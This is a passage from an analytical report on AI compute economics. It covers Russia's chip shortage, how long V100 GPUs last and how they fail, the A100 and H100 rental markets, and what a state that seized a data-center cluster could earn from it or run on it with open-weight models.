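The shortage of hardware alone is enough to keep Russian companies from training frontier models. The five clusters would need 27 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and no plausible improvement in methods would let them compete. Even the imported servers would need more than four years. German Gref, Sber's chief executive, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace.

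But unrestricted access to chips would not have closed the gap, because Russian companies have much less money than their American rivals. Sber earned about 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024, or roughly $17 billion. The 200,000 H100s in the earlier calculations would cost $5 billion, excluding buildings and networking, so Sber might have afforded one such cluster. It could not have kept up with global spending on AI chips and data centers, which was on course to reach almost $1 trillion a year. Yandex, which earns far less, would have struggled to buy even one cluster.

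Russia also lost about 100,000 IT specialists in 2022, a tenth of the total, according to Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development. He told parliament that December that most of them still worked for Russian companies. The figure covers the whole industry, and the loss of a few experienced AI researchers could matter more than the total.

A shortage of data is the least convincing explanation. Russian is one of the most common languages on the web, Yandex has its own search index, and Russian developers can also collect English text. They may have less of the data that improves models late in training, such as expert answers and usage records from millions of paying customers.

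Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024 and kept some international ones, which became the cloud company Nebius. The Moscow Times reports that by June 2025 Nebius had a system with more than ten times the peak speed of Chervonenkis. The system's core count implies that it has almost 5,000 H200s. That is close to the number of A100s in all five Russian clusters combined, but the H200s have more than three times the AI computing power.

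Yandex and Nebius share a founder and years of engineering experience, but only Nebius can buy openly from Nvidia. Nebius can also raise money abroad, and it won a $135 million Israeli grant to build another supercomputer. Its faster growth reflects access to both chips and capital, and comparing the two companies can't show how much each contributed.

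## Nvidia's V100: chips that outlived their usefulness

Nvidia released the V100 in 2017, three years before the A100s in Russia's clusters. It was the company's first chip with tensor cores, the matrix-arithmetic units central to all its later AI chips. Many original owners have since replaced their V100s, so the V100 is the first tensor-core chip whose working life outsiders can follow almost to the end. On the evidence so far, most V100s still worked when their owners gave them up.

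### The end of Summit

The best-known V100 machine was Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It opened in 2018 as the world's fastest computer, with a peak speed of 200 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, according to the laboratory's computing facility, OLCF (2023). Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024* lists Summit as having 27,648 V100s and drawing 13 MW.

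A V100 does 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about an eighth as many as an H100. Summit's chips together therefore equal about 3,500 H100s, or 0.3% of Colossus 2 as of July 2026. In 8-bit work, Summit would match only about 1,750 H100s, because an H100 doubles its speed while the V100's tensor cores have no 8-bit mode.

Oak Ridge had planned to run Summit for five years. OLCF's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) says the laboratory meant to dismantle it at the end of 2023 to prepare for a new machine. Its successor, Frontier, was already running. Bronson Messer, the facility's director of science, also mentioned limited floor space, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Summit supercomputer has life extended by 12 months*. But scientists still wanted time on Summit, and the room would be available for another year. The laboratory kept the machine on for 108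 more research projects, according to OLCF's *Summit's Bonus Year of Scientific Achievement* (2024). OLCF's *HPSS Decommission and Kronos Availability* announced the final shutdown for 15 November 2024.

These reasons don't include worn-out chips, and there was little sign of them in Summit's last year of operation. Abraham, Abston and colleagues (2025) found in *2024 OLCF Operational Assessment Report* that the machine was available for 98.9% of its scheduled time. Users' jobs filled 73% of the available hours, compared with 87% on Frontier. In the final month, only about 0.5% of Summit's servers were idle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Summit supercomputer gets virtual farewell on Zoom*.

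Summit's average time between unscheduled shutdowns fell from 4,205 hours in 2023 to 2,351 in 2024. Under the formula that Abraham and colleagues use, that means the whole machine had one unscheduled shutdown in 2023 and two in 2024. They trace the problem to the old storage system, which was failing. The network technology that connected it to Summit was no longer on sale, so Oak Ridge had to buy a newer kind, which at first didn't communicate reliably with the rest of the machine. A government holding a seized cluster could have the same trouble with disks, switches or pumps long before it ran short of accelerators, and it couldn't call the manufacturer for help.

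Summit was still the ninth-fastest computer in the TOP500 when Oak Ridge announced its retirement, but it had only about 0.05% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2024. That estimate assumes the world stock tripled during 2025, from about 6.7 million H100 equivalents to 20 million. Colossus 1, which opened two months before Summit closed, had almost 29 times Summit's 16-bit speed.

Oak Ridge retired Summit because it had better uses for the building, so the retirement date is weak evidence of how long a government would keep an aging cluster. At an assumed 2.8 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the data center's power use, Summit's 13 MW could power about 4,600 B300s, which together would have three times Summit's 16-bit speed. An owner who can't buy B300s gains nothing by removing its old chips, and would probably keep them in service well past the age at which a laboratory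 or cloud company would scrap them.

### How often chips die

Published failure figures often count something other than dead chips. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026), for example, describes an Oak Ridge analysis of 250,000 GPU failure logs from Summit in 2020. That is nine logs for every V100, but each log records an error, and a chip can recover from most errors. Summit ran for four more years.

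Meta's training of its largest Llama 3.1 model often causes the same confusion. According to a summary of Meta's figures by Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, the run used about 16,000 H100s and stopped 466 times over 54 days, with 419 of those interruptions unplanned. Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' memory, 54 to software bugs and 35 to network switches and cables. All the chips work in step, so one fault can stop the whole job until the operators restart it from a saved copy. The run still made progress about 90% of the time.

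If each of the 419 interruptions had been caused by a chip failing permanently, Meta would have been losing 17% of its H100s a year. Counting only the 220 that involved a GPU or its memory lowers the rate to 9%. That is still an upper limit for those two categories, because a chip that causes an interruption may work normally after a reset.

The most detailed academic evidence comes from Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois's supercomputing center, NCSA. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied its 1,168 Nvidia chips over 855 days, from January 2022 to May 2024. They collected error messages from every server, merged repeats from the same chip within five seconds, and matched the resulting errors to users' failed jobs. They excluded two kinds of error that usually come from users' programs and don't affect the chip's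 health.

Across Delta's cluster, the links between chips in the same server produced an error about every seven hours, which would come to about 3,000 over the whole period, or more than two per chip. A third of these errors didn't stop the running job. The weakest component was a small helper processor that Nvidia added in the A100's generation. When it failed, staff had to reboot the server, which in one case took 23 hours. Even so, Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time.

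Memory errors occurred at less than a thirtieth of the rate of errors in the rest of the chip's hardware. This matters for long-term survival because an A100 or H100 repairs its memory by switching from a bad row of cells to a spare one, and it has a limited number of spares. Once a section of memory has no spares left, the repair fails, and Delta's staff replace chips whose repairs keep failing. An owner with no replacements would have to give up such chips or accept more crashes.

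Delta's H100s were still being introduced during the study and were busy only about 20% of the time, so they are weak evidence of how H100s age under heavy use.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted V100 failures directly in a much smaller cluster. They built it from 128 second-hand V100s and recorded every hardware problem for a year. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a reset. The other eight destroyed five ordinary processors, two network cards and one V100. That is a V100 failure rate of 0.8% a year, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 4%. The builders had also stress-tested the chips beforehand and thrown out the weak ones.

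France's Jean Zay supercomputer, which started with V100s in 2019, suggests how long chips can stay useful to a public laboratory. Its operators keep GPUs busy 85% to 94% of the time for five to six years, then move them to lighter work for several more. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) therefore spreads the emissions from making the chips over ten years. The site's H100s arrived only in 2024, so their ten-year life is an accounting assumption.

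This evidence makes the 5% annual attrition used in the earlier projections look cautious for chips like the V100. After nine years, 91% of a stock would still work if 1% failed each year, compared with 63% if 5% did. But newer chips run hotter. A V100 draws up to 300 watts, an H100 700 and a B300 1,100, and the higher power puts more strain on the chip, its memory and its cooling. H100s have been on the market for only four years and B300s for about one, so neither has a long reliability record yet. Until they do, 5% seems a reasonable assumption for a seized B300 campus.

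### Number formats and software

The V100 became less useful partly because AI developers moved to number formats it can't process quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace how each generation of tensor cores added formats. The V100's cores accept only standard 16-bit numbers. Later tensor cores also handle 8-bit integers and bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of values with less precision.

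Most developers now train in bfloat16 or shorter formats. A V100 owner can convert a bfloat16 model to standard 16-bit numbers, but that format can't hold values above about 65,000, which some models produce during their calculations. Someone then has to find and rescale the affected parts. With an 8-bit or 4-bit model, the owner can save memory by storing the parameters in their short form and expanding them just before each calculation. The V100 then does the arithmetic at its usual 16-bit speed and spends extra time on the conversion, so it runs slower than a newer chip would.

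In August 2025, eight years after the V100 came out, Nvidia dropped support for it in version 13 of CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. V100s can still run programs built with CUDA 12, but the loss of support matters more over time. New versions of the popular tools for running models increasingly require the newer CUDA, and new model designs come with fast code written for newer chips. Owners of V100s must either stay with older models and tools or employ programmers to adapt the new ones.

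If Nvidia again waited eight years to end support, the H100 would lose it in about 2030 and the B300 in about 2033. Those dates are rough, since the company doesn't follow a fixed interval. On any such schedule, a seized Blackwell campus would lose nearly all of its share of world computing power years before Nvidia stopped supporting its chips in software updates.

Cloud companies have also been removing their V100s. Microsoft retired the main V100 servers in its Azure cloud in September 2025, more than seven years after introducing them. Like Oak Ridge, a cloud company can fill the space with something faster, and its customers can move to newer machines.

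### A cluster of $60 chips

Cao and colleagues built a machine called DumpsterCluster to test whether these discarded chips could run modern language models. Each of its 16 servers held eight V100s with 16 GB of memory apiece. The processors, circuit boards and network cards were second-hand too. The researchers paid $170 to $215 per V100 in mid-2024, and about $32,000 for the whole cluster. By March 2026, a V100 bought in bulk cost $50 to $60, and the same cluster would have cost $22,000.

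The V100 launched at $10,000, so it has lost more than 99% of its value. An A100 with 40 GB of memory has fallen 84%, from $12,000 to $1,900. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to the prices of each chip and concluded that prices fall faster as chips age. The V100 curve fits their data almost perfectly, but it gives a price of about $700 for May 2024, when they bought their own V100s at $215 each. They took the curve's data from eBay listings and bought their own chips in bulk, which may explain part of the difference. The individual prices are safer to rely on than the curve.

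In the same comparison, a second-hand H100 cost $18,500, over 300 times as much as a V100, but was eight times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. The V100's low price reflects weak demand at a time when companies were competing for almost any newer accelerator.

The researchers tested the cluster on two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and needs about 140 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, far more than one V100 can hold. Engineers usually split every layer of such a model across several chips, which then combine their results at each layer. That requires fast links, and the V100's links are a third as fast as the H100's. Cao and colleagues instead wrote software that places whole layers on separate chips, in a chain of up to 80. Each chip passes a small result to the next and starts on another user's request while the ordinary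 processors handle the transfer.

The table shows how many tokens per second each system handled with the 70-billion-parameter model, for all users combined.

| Test | 128 V100s | 8 H100s | 8 B200s | V100s needed to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts, short answers | 1,512 | 19,885 | 37,045 | 210 |
| Short prompts, long answers | 2,536 | 10,372 | 24,695 | 65 |
| Typical chatbot conversations | 3,520 | 5,265 | 41,857 | 24 |

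Across the three comparisons, 128 V100s produced between a thirteenth and two-thirds as many tokens as eight H100s, despite having twice the 16-bit speed and more than four times the memory bandwidth. At the same rates, Summit's 27,648 V100s would have matched between 130 and 1,200 H100s on this model, instead of the 3,500 that their arithmetic speed implies. Summit had different links and software, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows how far H100-equivalents can overstate what a stock of old chips can do.

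The results for 128 V100s are exactly eight times the results for 16, which suggests that the researchers multiplied a smaller measurement or ran eight separate copies of the model. They also tested the H100s with an older version of the serving software than they used for the B200s, so an H100 system with current software would probably do better. The V100s' relative performance varied widely between tests. With the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, it took 17 V100s to match an H100 on long prompts but about 180 on long answers.

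A high total speed can also come with long waits for each user. When whole layers sit on separate chips, only one chip at a time works on a given user's next token. The chips therefore have to read all 140 GB of parameters at the speed of a single V100's memory, 900 GB per second. That limits each user to about six tokens per second, however many chips the owner has. This is close to reading speed and would do for a chatbot, but a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering would take 26 minutes. Eight H100s that share every layer could in principle do it in under a minute.

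### Power and other limits

Cao and colleagues report energy use only indirectly, through electricity costs and carbon emissions. Dividing the emissions they report for the long-prompt test by the carbon intensity of the Chinese grid gives about 1.7 kilowatt-hours per million tokens for the V100s and 0.056 for the H100s, a 30-fold difference.

The true gap in energy per token may be larger. At 1,512 tokens per second, the V100 figure implies that the cluster drew 9.2 kilowatts, or 72 watts per chip. A V100 can draw 300 watts, and the result is the same 72 watts in every test, which suggests that the power draw was assumed rather than measured. The same calculation gives about 500 watts for an H100. If the V100s drew close to their limit, they would use more than 100 times as much energy per token as the H100s.

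At Chinese industrial electricity prices, the V100s cost $0.07 per million tokens over three years on the long-answer test, including the purchase of the chips, compared with $0.16 for the second-hand H100s. If the V100s used four times as much electricity, their cost would rise to about $0.20, which could reverse some of the study's conclusions about cost. On the long-prompt test, the V100s already cost more than the H100s, at $0.12 compared with $0.08.

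A government with plenty of electricity might accept those costs, but it could have more trouble finding skilled programmers. DumpsterCluster relied on software its builders wrote, and they warn that owners of unsupported hardware have to do their own diagnosis and repair. They also set aside 10% extra chips to cover failures.

Cao and colleagues limit their claims to inference. Slow links would hold back training, and one failure during a run of several weeks can force operators to repeat work. Fine-tuning a small model would be easier, but Cao and colleagues didn't test it.

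The study shows that working V100s can still serve a capable model that Meta published in 2024, seven years after the chip came out. It doesn't show that a chip can survive nine years of constant heavy use. Although the V100 design is nine years old, the chips in the cluster are probably younger and had typically spent about three years in a data center before their owners sold them. Larger open-weight models would need more V100s and longer chains, with more links that could fail. Chips with much more memory, such as the 80 GB H100, should handle the same kind of work considerably more easily at the same age.

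## A100 and H100 rentals: why old chips still earn money

Owners have scrapped many V100s, but they still rent out A100s and H100s. By October 2026, rents for both had risen since the start of the year. A stock of chips can therefore earn its owner more even as its share of the world's computing power collapses. These rents also give a rough idea of what a seized cluster would earn if it kept its ordinary customers.

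### The dispute over useful life

When a company buys a chip, its accounts spread the price over the chip's expected useful life, a practice called depreciation. A $30,000 chip counts as a cost of $5,000 a year over six years, or $10,000 a year over three. The cash spent is the same either way, but the choice makes a large difference to reported profits while the company is buying a lot of chips.

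In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the largest cloud companies of overestimating how long their chips will last. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, he estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by spreading the chips' cost over five or six years. Nvidia now releases a new design about once a year, so he expects old chips to lose their earning power well before the companies finish writing them off. In 2024 an unnamed Google architect had given an even shorter estimate of one to three years for a data-center chip's service life, which is hard to reconcile with the low failure rates of V100s.

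The companies replied that customers still want the old chips. Mike Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, said that when one contract for H100s expired, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said A100s sold six years earlier were still fully utilized. In August 2026 Intrator announced a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. That is nine years after the A100 came out, which is longer than even a six-year depreciation schedule.

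These replies only partly answer Burry, because a chip can be fully booked at a rent too low to justify its value in the accounts. The chips in CoreWeave's contract may also be less than nine years old in 2029, since Nvidia kept selling A100s for years after 2020. But the 95% renewal is evidence about income as well as use, and Burry's critics would need similar renewals across the whole market to answer him fully.

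Chips may also repay their cost before their age matters. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate that deploying a rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building. They found that large cloud companies quoted yearly rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million for such a rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. A fully rented rack would repay its cost within about a year, so whether it lasted three years or six would matter much less.

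Quoted prices make that result look better than it is, because large customers usually negotiate. Liquid Compute, a startup that tracks rental prices, put the B300 at $4.55 an hour in late 2025, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. At that rent, the same rack would pay for itself in about 20 months, still less than three years, not counting interest and idle time. Carpinelli and colleagues also expect owners to move older chips to less demanding work, but warn that frequent replacement will leave cloud companies with less cash for their investors.

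A state that seized a cluster would have paid nothing for the chips, so it would only need their output to be worth more than the cost of running them.

### What an hour costs

H100 rents rose in the summer of 2026. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the trading platform Ornn's index put the hourly rent at $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips had turned to the H100 instead. The later prices in the table come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name its index.

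| Chip | 7 September 2026 | 28 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.56 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.52 |
| B300 | — | $10.85 |

The two columns may use different methods, so the H100's apparent fall in rental price may not be real. Comparing chips within each column is safer. An H100 rented for about half as much as a B200 in September and a little under a third as much in November. The H200 and H100 have the same H100e rating, yet the H200 cost more than twice as much to rent in November. Customers seem to value the H200's better memory far more than its H100e rating reflects.

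A100 rents have risen less. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a chart of Ornn's data showing A100 rents above their January level. Asianet Newsable reported a rise of 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200 over the same period. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian-language report on the same chart, gives 9% for the A100, 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200. Some of these figures may be measured against a depreciation schedule instead of January rents, since a16z also said that rents were 9% to 143% above what six-year straight-line depreciation would imply. In both reports, the A100 is slightly up and the H200 has gained the most. According to the Russian report, most rents fell in the first quarter, and H100 and B200 rents dropped to about 23% below their January level before recovering.

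Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the share of cloud companies' listed A100s that were rented rose from 74% to 90% between March and September. The number listed also grew by 13%, so the amount of rented A100 capacity rose by more than a third. Rents rose 20% over the same months, though some of that was recovery from the first-quarter dip. The paper argues that open-weight models keep old chips in demand, but says it hasn't shown that they caused the rise.

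Ornn Data's analysts also estimate prices for longer contracts, though customers may not be able to rent at those prices. They put the hourly price of a five-year A100 contract at 80% of the one-month price, compared with 60% for an H100 and 54% for a B200 or B300. The A100's discount may be the smallest because its price has less room to fall. Newer chips rent at a premium that depends on the present shortage, and a five-year customer expects that premium to shrink.

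Some companies report much larger gains. Nvidia's Kress said that customers renewing Hopper contracts had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The cloud company IREN says it has contracted H100s at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. Both companies were speaking to investors, who had been asking whether old chips hold their value, and Kress's "up to" describes the best renewals. A contract signed when H100s were cheap could also double in price without becoming expensive.

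Cao and colleagues found that second-hand A100 prices have fallen 84% since 2020. That is consistent with rising rents, because the rental figures cover only part of 2026. But their price of $1,900 looks very low for a chip whose rent is rising. Even at $1 an hour, a fully booked A100 would bring in that much in under three months.

Rental and second-hand prices probably differ because rent covers a chip in a working server, with power, cooling and a network connection, while the buyer of a second-hand chip has to provide all of that. If powered space is scarce, an installed A100 can earn good money even when a loose one sells cheaply on eBay. A seized cluster's chips would already be installed, so second-hand prices would understate its usefulness.

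### Who publishes the prices

Most of these figures come from companies with a stake in the rental market. Ornn helps cloud companies find customers for their chips, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, and raised $33 million in a round led by a16z's crypto fund. The a16z chart therefore uses data from a company that a16z partly owns. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) describes plans for futures that would settle on Ornn's index. Ornn says it builds the index only from completed transactions.

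Its rivals also have commercial interests. Liquid Compute has applied to open an exchange for computing futures. Silicon Data doesn't broker deals, but it sells its data and has licensed its H100 and B200 indexes for planned futures. Its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page announces investments by Bank of America and Citi. SemiAnalysis helps AI laboratories find chips to rent, and says in *The Great GPU Shortage* that its H100 index draws partly on deals it is arranging. S&P Global Energy, which has long published power and gas prices, launched daily prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 in the autumn, but not for the A100.

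These interests don't show that any index is wrong, and a company that wants traders to settle contracts on its prices has a strong reason to make them credible. Differences in method may be a bigger problem. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed H100 rentals with a set of advertised prices. The completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% higher. For the B300, Liquid Compute's November price was $7.19, a third below the one EconoTimes published. The data don't support an estimate of H100 rent more precise than "about $3" an hour.

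### Why rent can rise while compute share falls

Rent depends on how much customers want computing power relative to how much there is. Compute share depends only on how much there is. In a simple model where every unit of computing power earns the same,

average rent = total spending on computing / total stock.

Suppose the world's stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year and spending on computing triples. The average rent per unit rises by 20%, because 3 divided by 2.5 is 1.2. An owner whose stock hasn't changed earns 20% more, but its shares of the world's computing power and of the world's spending on computing both fall by 60%.

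If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold a year, an H100 owner's share of it roughly halved between January and October 2026. Over the same period, the rental price of an H100 rose 35%, by Asianet Newsable's figures. A commercial owner could spend the extra income on newer chips. An owner barred from buying them could spend it on other things, but not on the chips it needed to keep its share of compute.

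As a chip becomes strategically obsolete, its rent falls relative to that of newer chips. The gap in dollars can widen without this happening, because it also grows when all rents rise by the same percentage. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, noted in April that the gap between B200 and H200 rents had widened to $1.80 an hour, and took this as a sign that older chips lose value when new models need new designs. Between September and November, that gap grew from $2.19 to $2.64, but the H200's rent also rose from 68% to 72% of the B200's, while the H100's rent fell relative to both.

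### What could bring rents down

More new chips or weaker demand would lower rents, and signs of a surplus appeared in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, summarized in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, described "a sudden overhang of supply". One executive said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

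SpaceX has also cut its asking price for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15 or more an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis note relayed in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). According to the same note, SpaceX is looking for new customers for about 50,000 H200s, at around $5 an hour, because Anthropic may not renew its contract for them. Neither company has confirmed this. Analysts at New Street Research think SpaceX is bringing its prices for small customers closer to what Anthropic and Google already pay, and they don't see a collapse.

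It is too early to say whether this is a turning point. EconoTimes reported that rents for the H100, H200 and B200 all rose in the week to 28 November. Most rentals also run under private long-term contracts, which short-term prices seldom affect. But a lasting fall in Blackwell rents would eventually lower H100 rents too. A B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so if its rent fell 30% from $9.52, the same amount of arithmetic would cost as much on a B200 as on an H100 rented at $2.95. Any further fall would give H100 customers a reason to switch, and those who also need memory would switch sooner.

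Cheaper tokens could also reduce what old chips earn. According to Observer, Kress said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. Customers won't keep paying more for a chip than its output is worth. H100 rents could still rise because better software gets more tokens from each chip, or because the average price fell as customers moved to smaller models. But if newer chips keep making tokens cheaper, a chip that produces the same number each hour will earn less.

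In a slump, rents would drop quickly. But if cloud companies then canceled their orders for new chips, an old cluster would keep its compute share for longer.

### When to switch a chip off

An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $0.13 an hour, or about $1,100 a year. That is less than 5% of a rent of $2.95 an hour. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate a yearly running cost for a Blackwell rack that works out to about $0.32 per chip-hour, including electricity, maintenance and networking. Even if an H100 cost that much to run, its rent could fall by almost 90% before the owner would save money by turning it off.

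Commercial owners retire chips much earlier because they take up power and space that newer chips could use. The table shows the yearly rent from one megawatt of fully booked chips. The B300 figures assume 2.8 kilowatts per chip and use both November prices.

| Chips | Number | Hourly rent per chip | Yearly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 770 | $2.95 | $20 million |
| B300, lower price | 360 | $7.19 | $22 million |
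| B300, higher price | 360 | $10.85 | $34 million |

The B300s would cost about $15 million at $43,000 each, plus servers and networking. The extra income would cover the cost of the chips in about 13 months at the higher rent. At the lower rent it would take about six years, so the exchange would make sense only if the owner could sell the H100s for a good price. Cao and colleagues found a price of $18,500 for a second-hand H100, which would be high enough. A buyer with spare power would then keep using the H100s.

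An owner that can't buy B300s has no such choice, so it should keep an H100 running for as long as the output is worth more than the electricity and upkeep. Suppose the output of one H100 is worth $2.95 an hour today and loses half its value every year. Its value would fall below $0.32 an hour in a little over three years, and below the cost of electricity alone in four and a half. If the value halved every two years instead, it would take over six years to reach the first point and nine to reach the second. A government might keep its chips running even longer if it had cheap power or no other source of computing for its own agencies.

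### What a seizing state could earn

If the first phase of Stargate UAE has 100,000 B300s, renting all of them out at $7.19 an hour would bring in $6.3 billion a year, more than the chips cost. Running them would cost about $0.3 billion. A state that seized the campus could collect that income only if customers were willing to rent from it.

Many potential customers wouldn't rent from a state that had seized a cluster. American companies would risk lawsuits and sanctions for using the machines, and any customer would have to trust its data to an owner that had just expelled the last tenant. Long contracts would be especially hard to sell. IREN says one customer prepaid about 90% of the cost of the chips for a five-year contract, but nobody is likely to pay a seizing state years in advance, so it would have to rely on short rentals.

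The size of the campus wouldn't help much either. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology site, Elon Musk claims that rents are rising for large, complete training clusters and falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips. Musk has large clusters to rent out, so he has a financial interest in this claim. If he's right, the best-paying customers are the few companies that train very large models, and most of those are American, so a seizing state would have to divide the campus among small customers, for whom rents are falling.

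The closest recent case is a group of data centers in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers. According to The Business Times, they had more capacity than they could rent out after Washington tightened its rules in November, and they tried to sell it to American companies. The B300's rent fell 7% across the market that Liquid Compute tracks. These data centers may have had to accept larger discounts, but they owned their chips legally and could look for customers in the United States. A state that had seized its chips would probably have to offer much larger discounts than they did.

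The table shows what the campus might bring in. The proportions rented and the discounts are only illustrations.

| Customers | Chips rented | Rent compared with the market | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers stay | 100% | 100% | $6.3 billion |
| Some stay, at a discount | 50% | 70% | $2.2 billion |
| Mostly domestic | 10% | 50% | $0.3 billion |

In the last row, the income roughly covers the running cost of the whole campus. It would be hard to find enough domestic customers for the machines, because the first 200 MW would use more than half as much electricity as all the UAE's data centers use now.

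Chinese companies could change this calculation. They pay high prices for American chips, and the American rule on remote access is meant to stop them from renting large numbers abroad. A state that had already lost its chip supply would have less reason to obey that rule. It might find Chinese customers willing to pay the full market rent or more, if those customers weren't afraid of American penalties.

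The state could also use the chips itself. Each hour of use would be worth what the state would have paid to rent a similar chip, or more if foreign cloud companies refused to serve it. But its agencies and companies would start with their most valuable work, so each additional chip would do less valuable work. For a government with modest needs, most of the campus's market value could disappear on the day of the seizure, long before the chips became old.

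## Running open-weight models on a fixed Hopper cluster

A state that couldn't find customers for a seized cluster could still run open-weight models on it for its own purposes. Their usefulness would depend on how well new models run on old chips. An example cluster of 100,000 H100s, roughly the size of Colossus 1 when it opened, would have 12,500 servers with eight chips each and draw about 130 MW, including cooling.

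A suitable model is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, most of them divided among 128 "experts", separate parts of the network that handle different tokens. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, each token passes through only four of these experts plus one that always runs, so the model uses about 52 billion parameters per token and does about a twentieth of the arithmetic it would if all of them were active.

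Mistral published the weights (the trained parameters) on 29 October 2026. The licence allows further training and commercial use, but anyone who offers the model to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. A government that had seized a data center might ignore that requirement. Mistral says the model scores higher than any other Western open-weight model on one widely used index, although Chinese open models score higher.

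### Fitting the model into memory

At 8 bits per parameter, the weights fill about 1,050 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, so each copy of the model needs two servers. At 4 bits, the weights shrink to 525 GB and fit on one. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters, which brings the total to about 590 GB and leaves only 50 GB of memory free.

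The server needs that space for the KV cache, the intermediate results that the model saves for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. DeepSeek V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token. If Mistral Large 4 needs the same, 50 GB holds about 700,000 tokens, shared among everyone using the server. The model accepts up to a million tokens per request, so one H100 server couldn't handle a maximum-length request. A server with eight B300s has 2,160 GB, enough for the 8-bit weights and more than 1,000 GB of cache.

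The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so software has to expand the numbers before computing with them, as on the V100. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the serving program vLLM's guide to running Mistral's previous large model, says the 4-bit version runs about as fast as the 8-bit version on A100s and H100s. The owner saves memory but gains no speed. The guide also recommends the 8-bit version for contexts above 64,000 tokens, because the 4-bit version performed worse there. If the same is true of Mistral Large 4, each copy of the model would need two H100 servers to work on long documents.

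An A100 also has 80 GB of memory, so eight of them can hold the 4-bit weights. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists one A100 server as enough for the previous model at 4 bits. But the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. With about a third of the H100's 16-bit speed and 60% of its memory bandwidth, it would produce between a third and 60% as much output as the H100. The gap is smaller per watt, because an eight-A100 server draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware, and an H100 server draws about 10.

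### Users and agents

Batching users together reduces memory reads per token less for a mixture-of-experts model than for a dense one, because different users' tokens go to different experts. An H100 server reads about 29 GB of active parameters to generate one token for a single user. To generate one token for each of 30 users, it reads about 60% of all the experts, or about 360 GB. Doubling the batch to 60 users raises this to about 500 GB, which is 1.4 times as much reading for twice as much output, so larger batches still increase efficiency. But each user also needs cache, and the H100 server's small memory fills up early, which limits both its total output and the length of conversations.

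SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* has the closest published measurements. These Kimi models, from Moonshot AI, have a trillion parameters and use 32 billion per token. Each test request contained about 8,000 tokens and each reply about 1,000. At 4-bit precision, an H200 handled up to 1,170 tokens per second, and each user received about 17 per second. The total appears to include input tokens, so only about a ninth of it is output.

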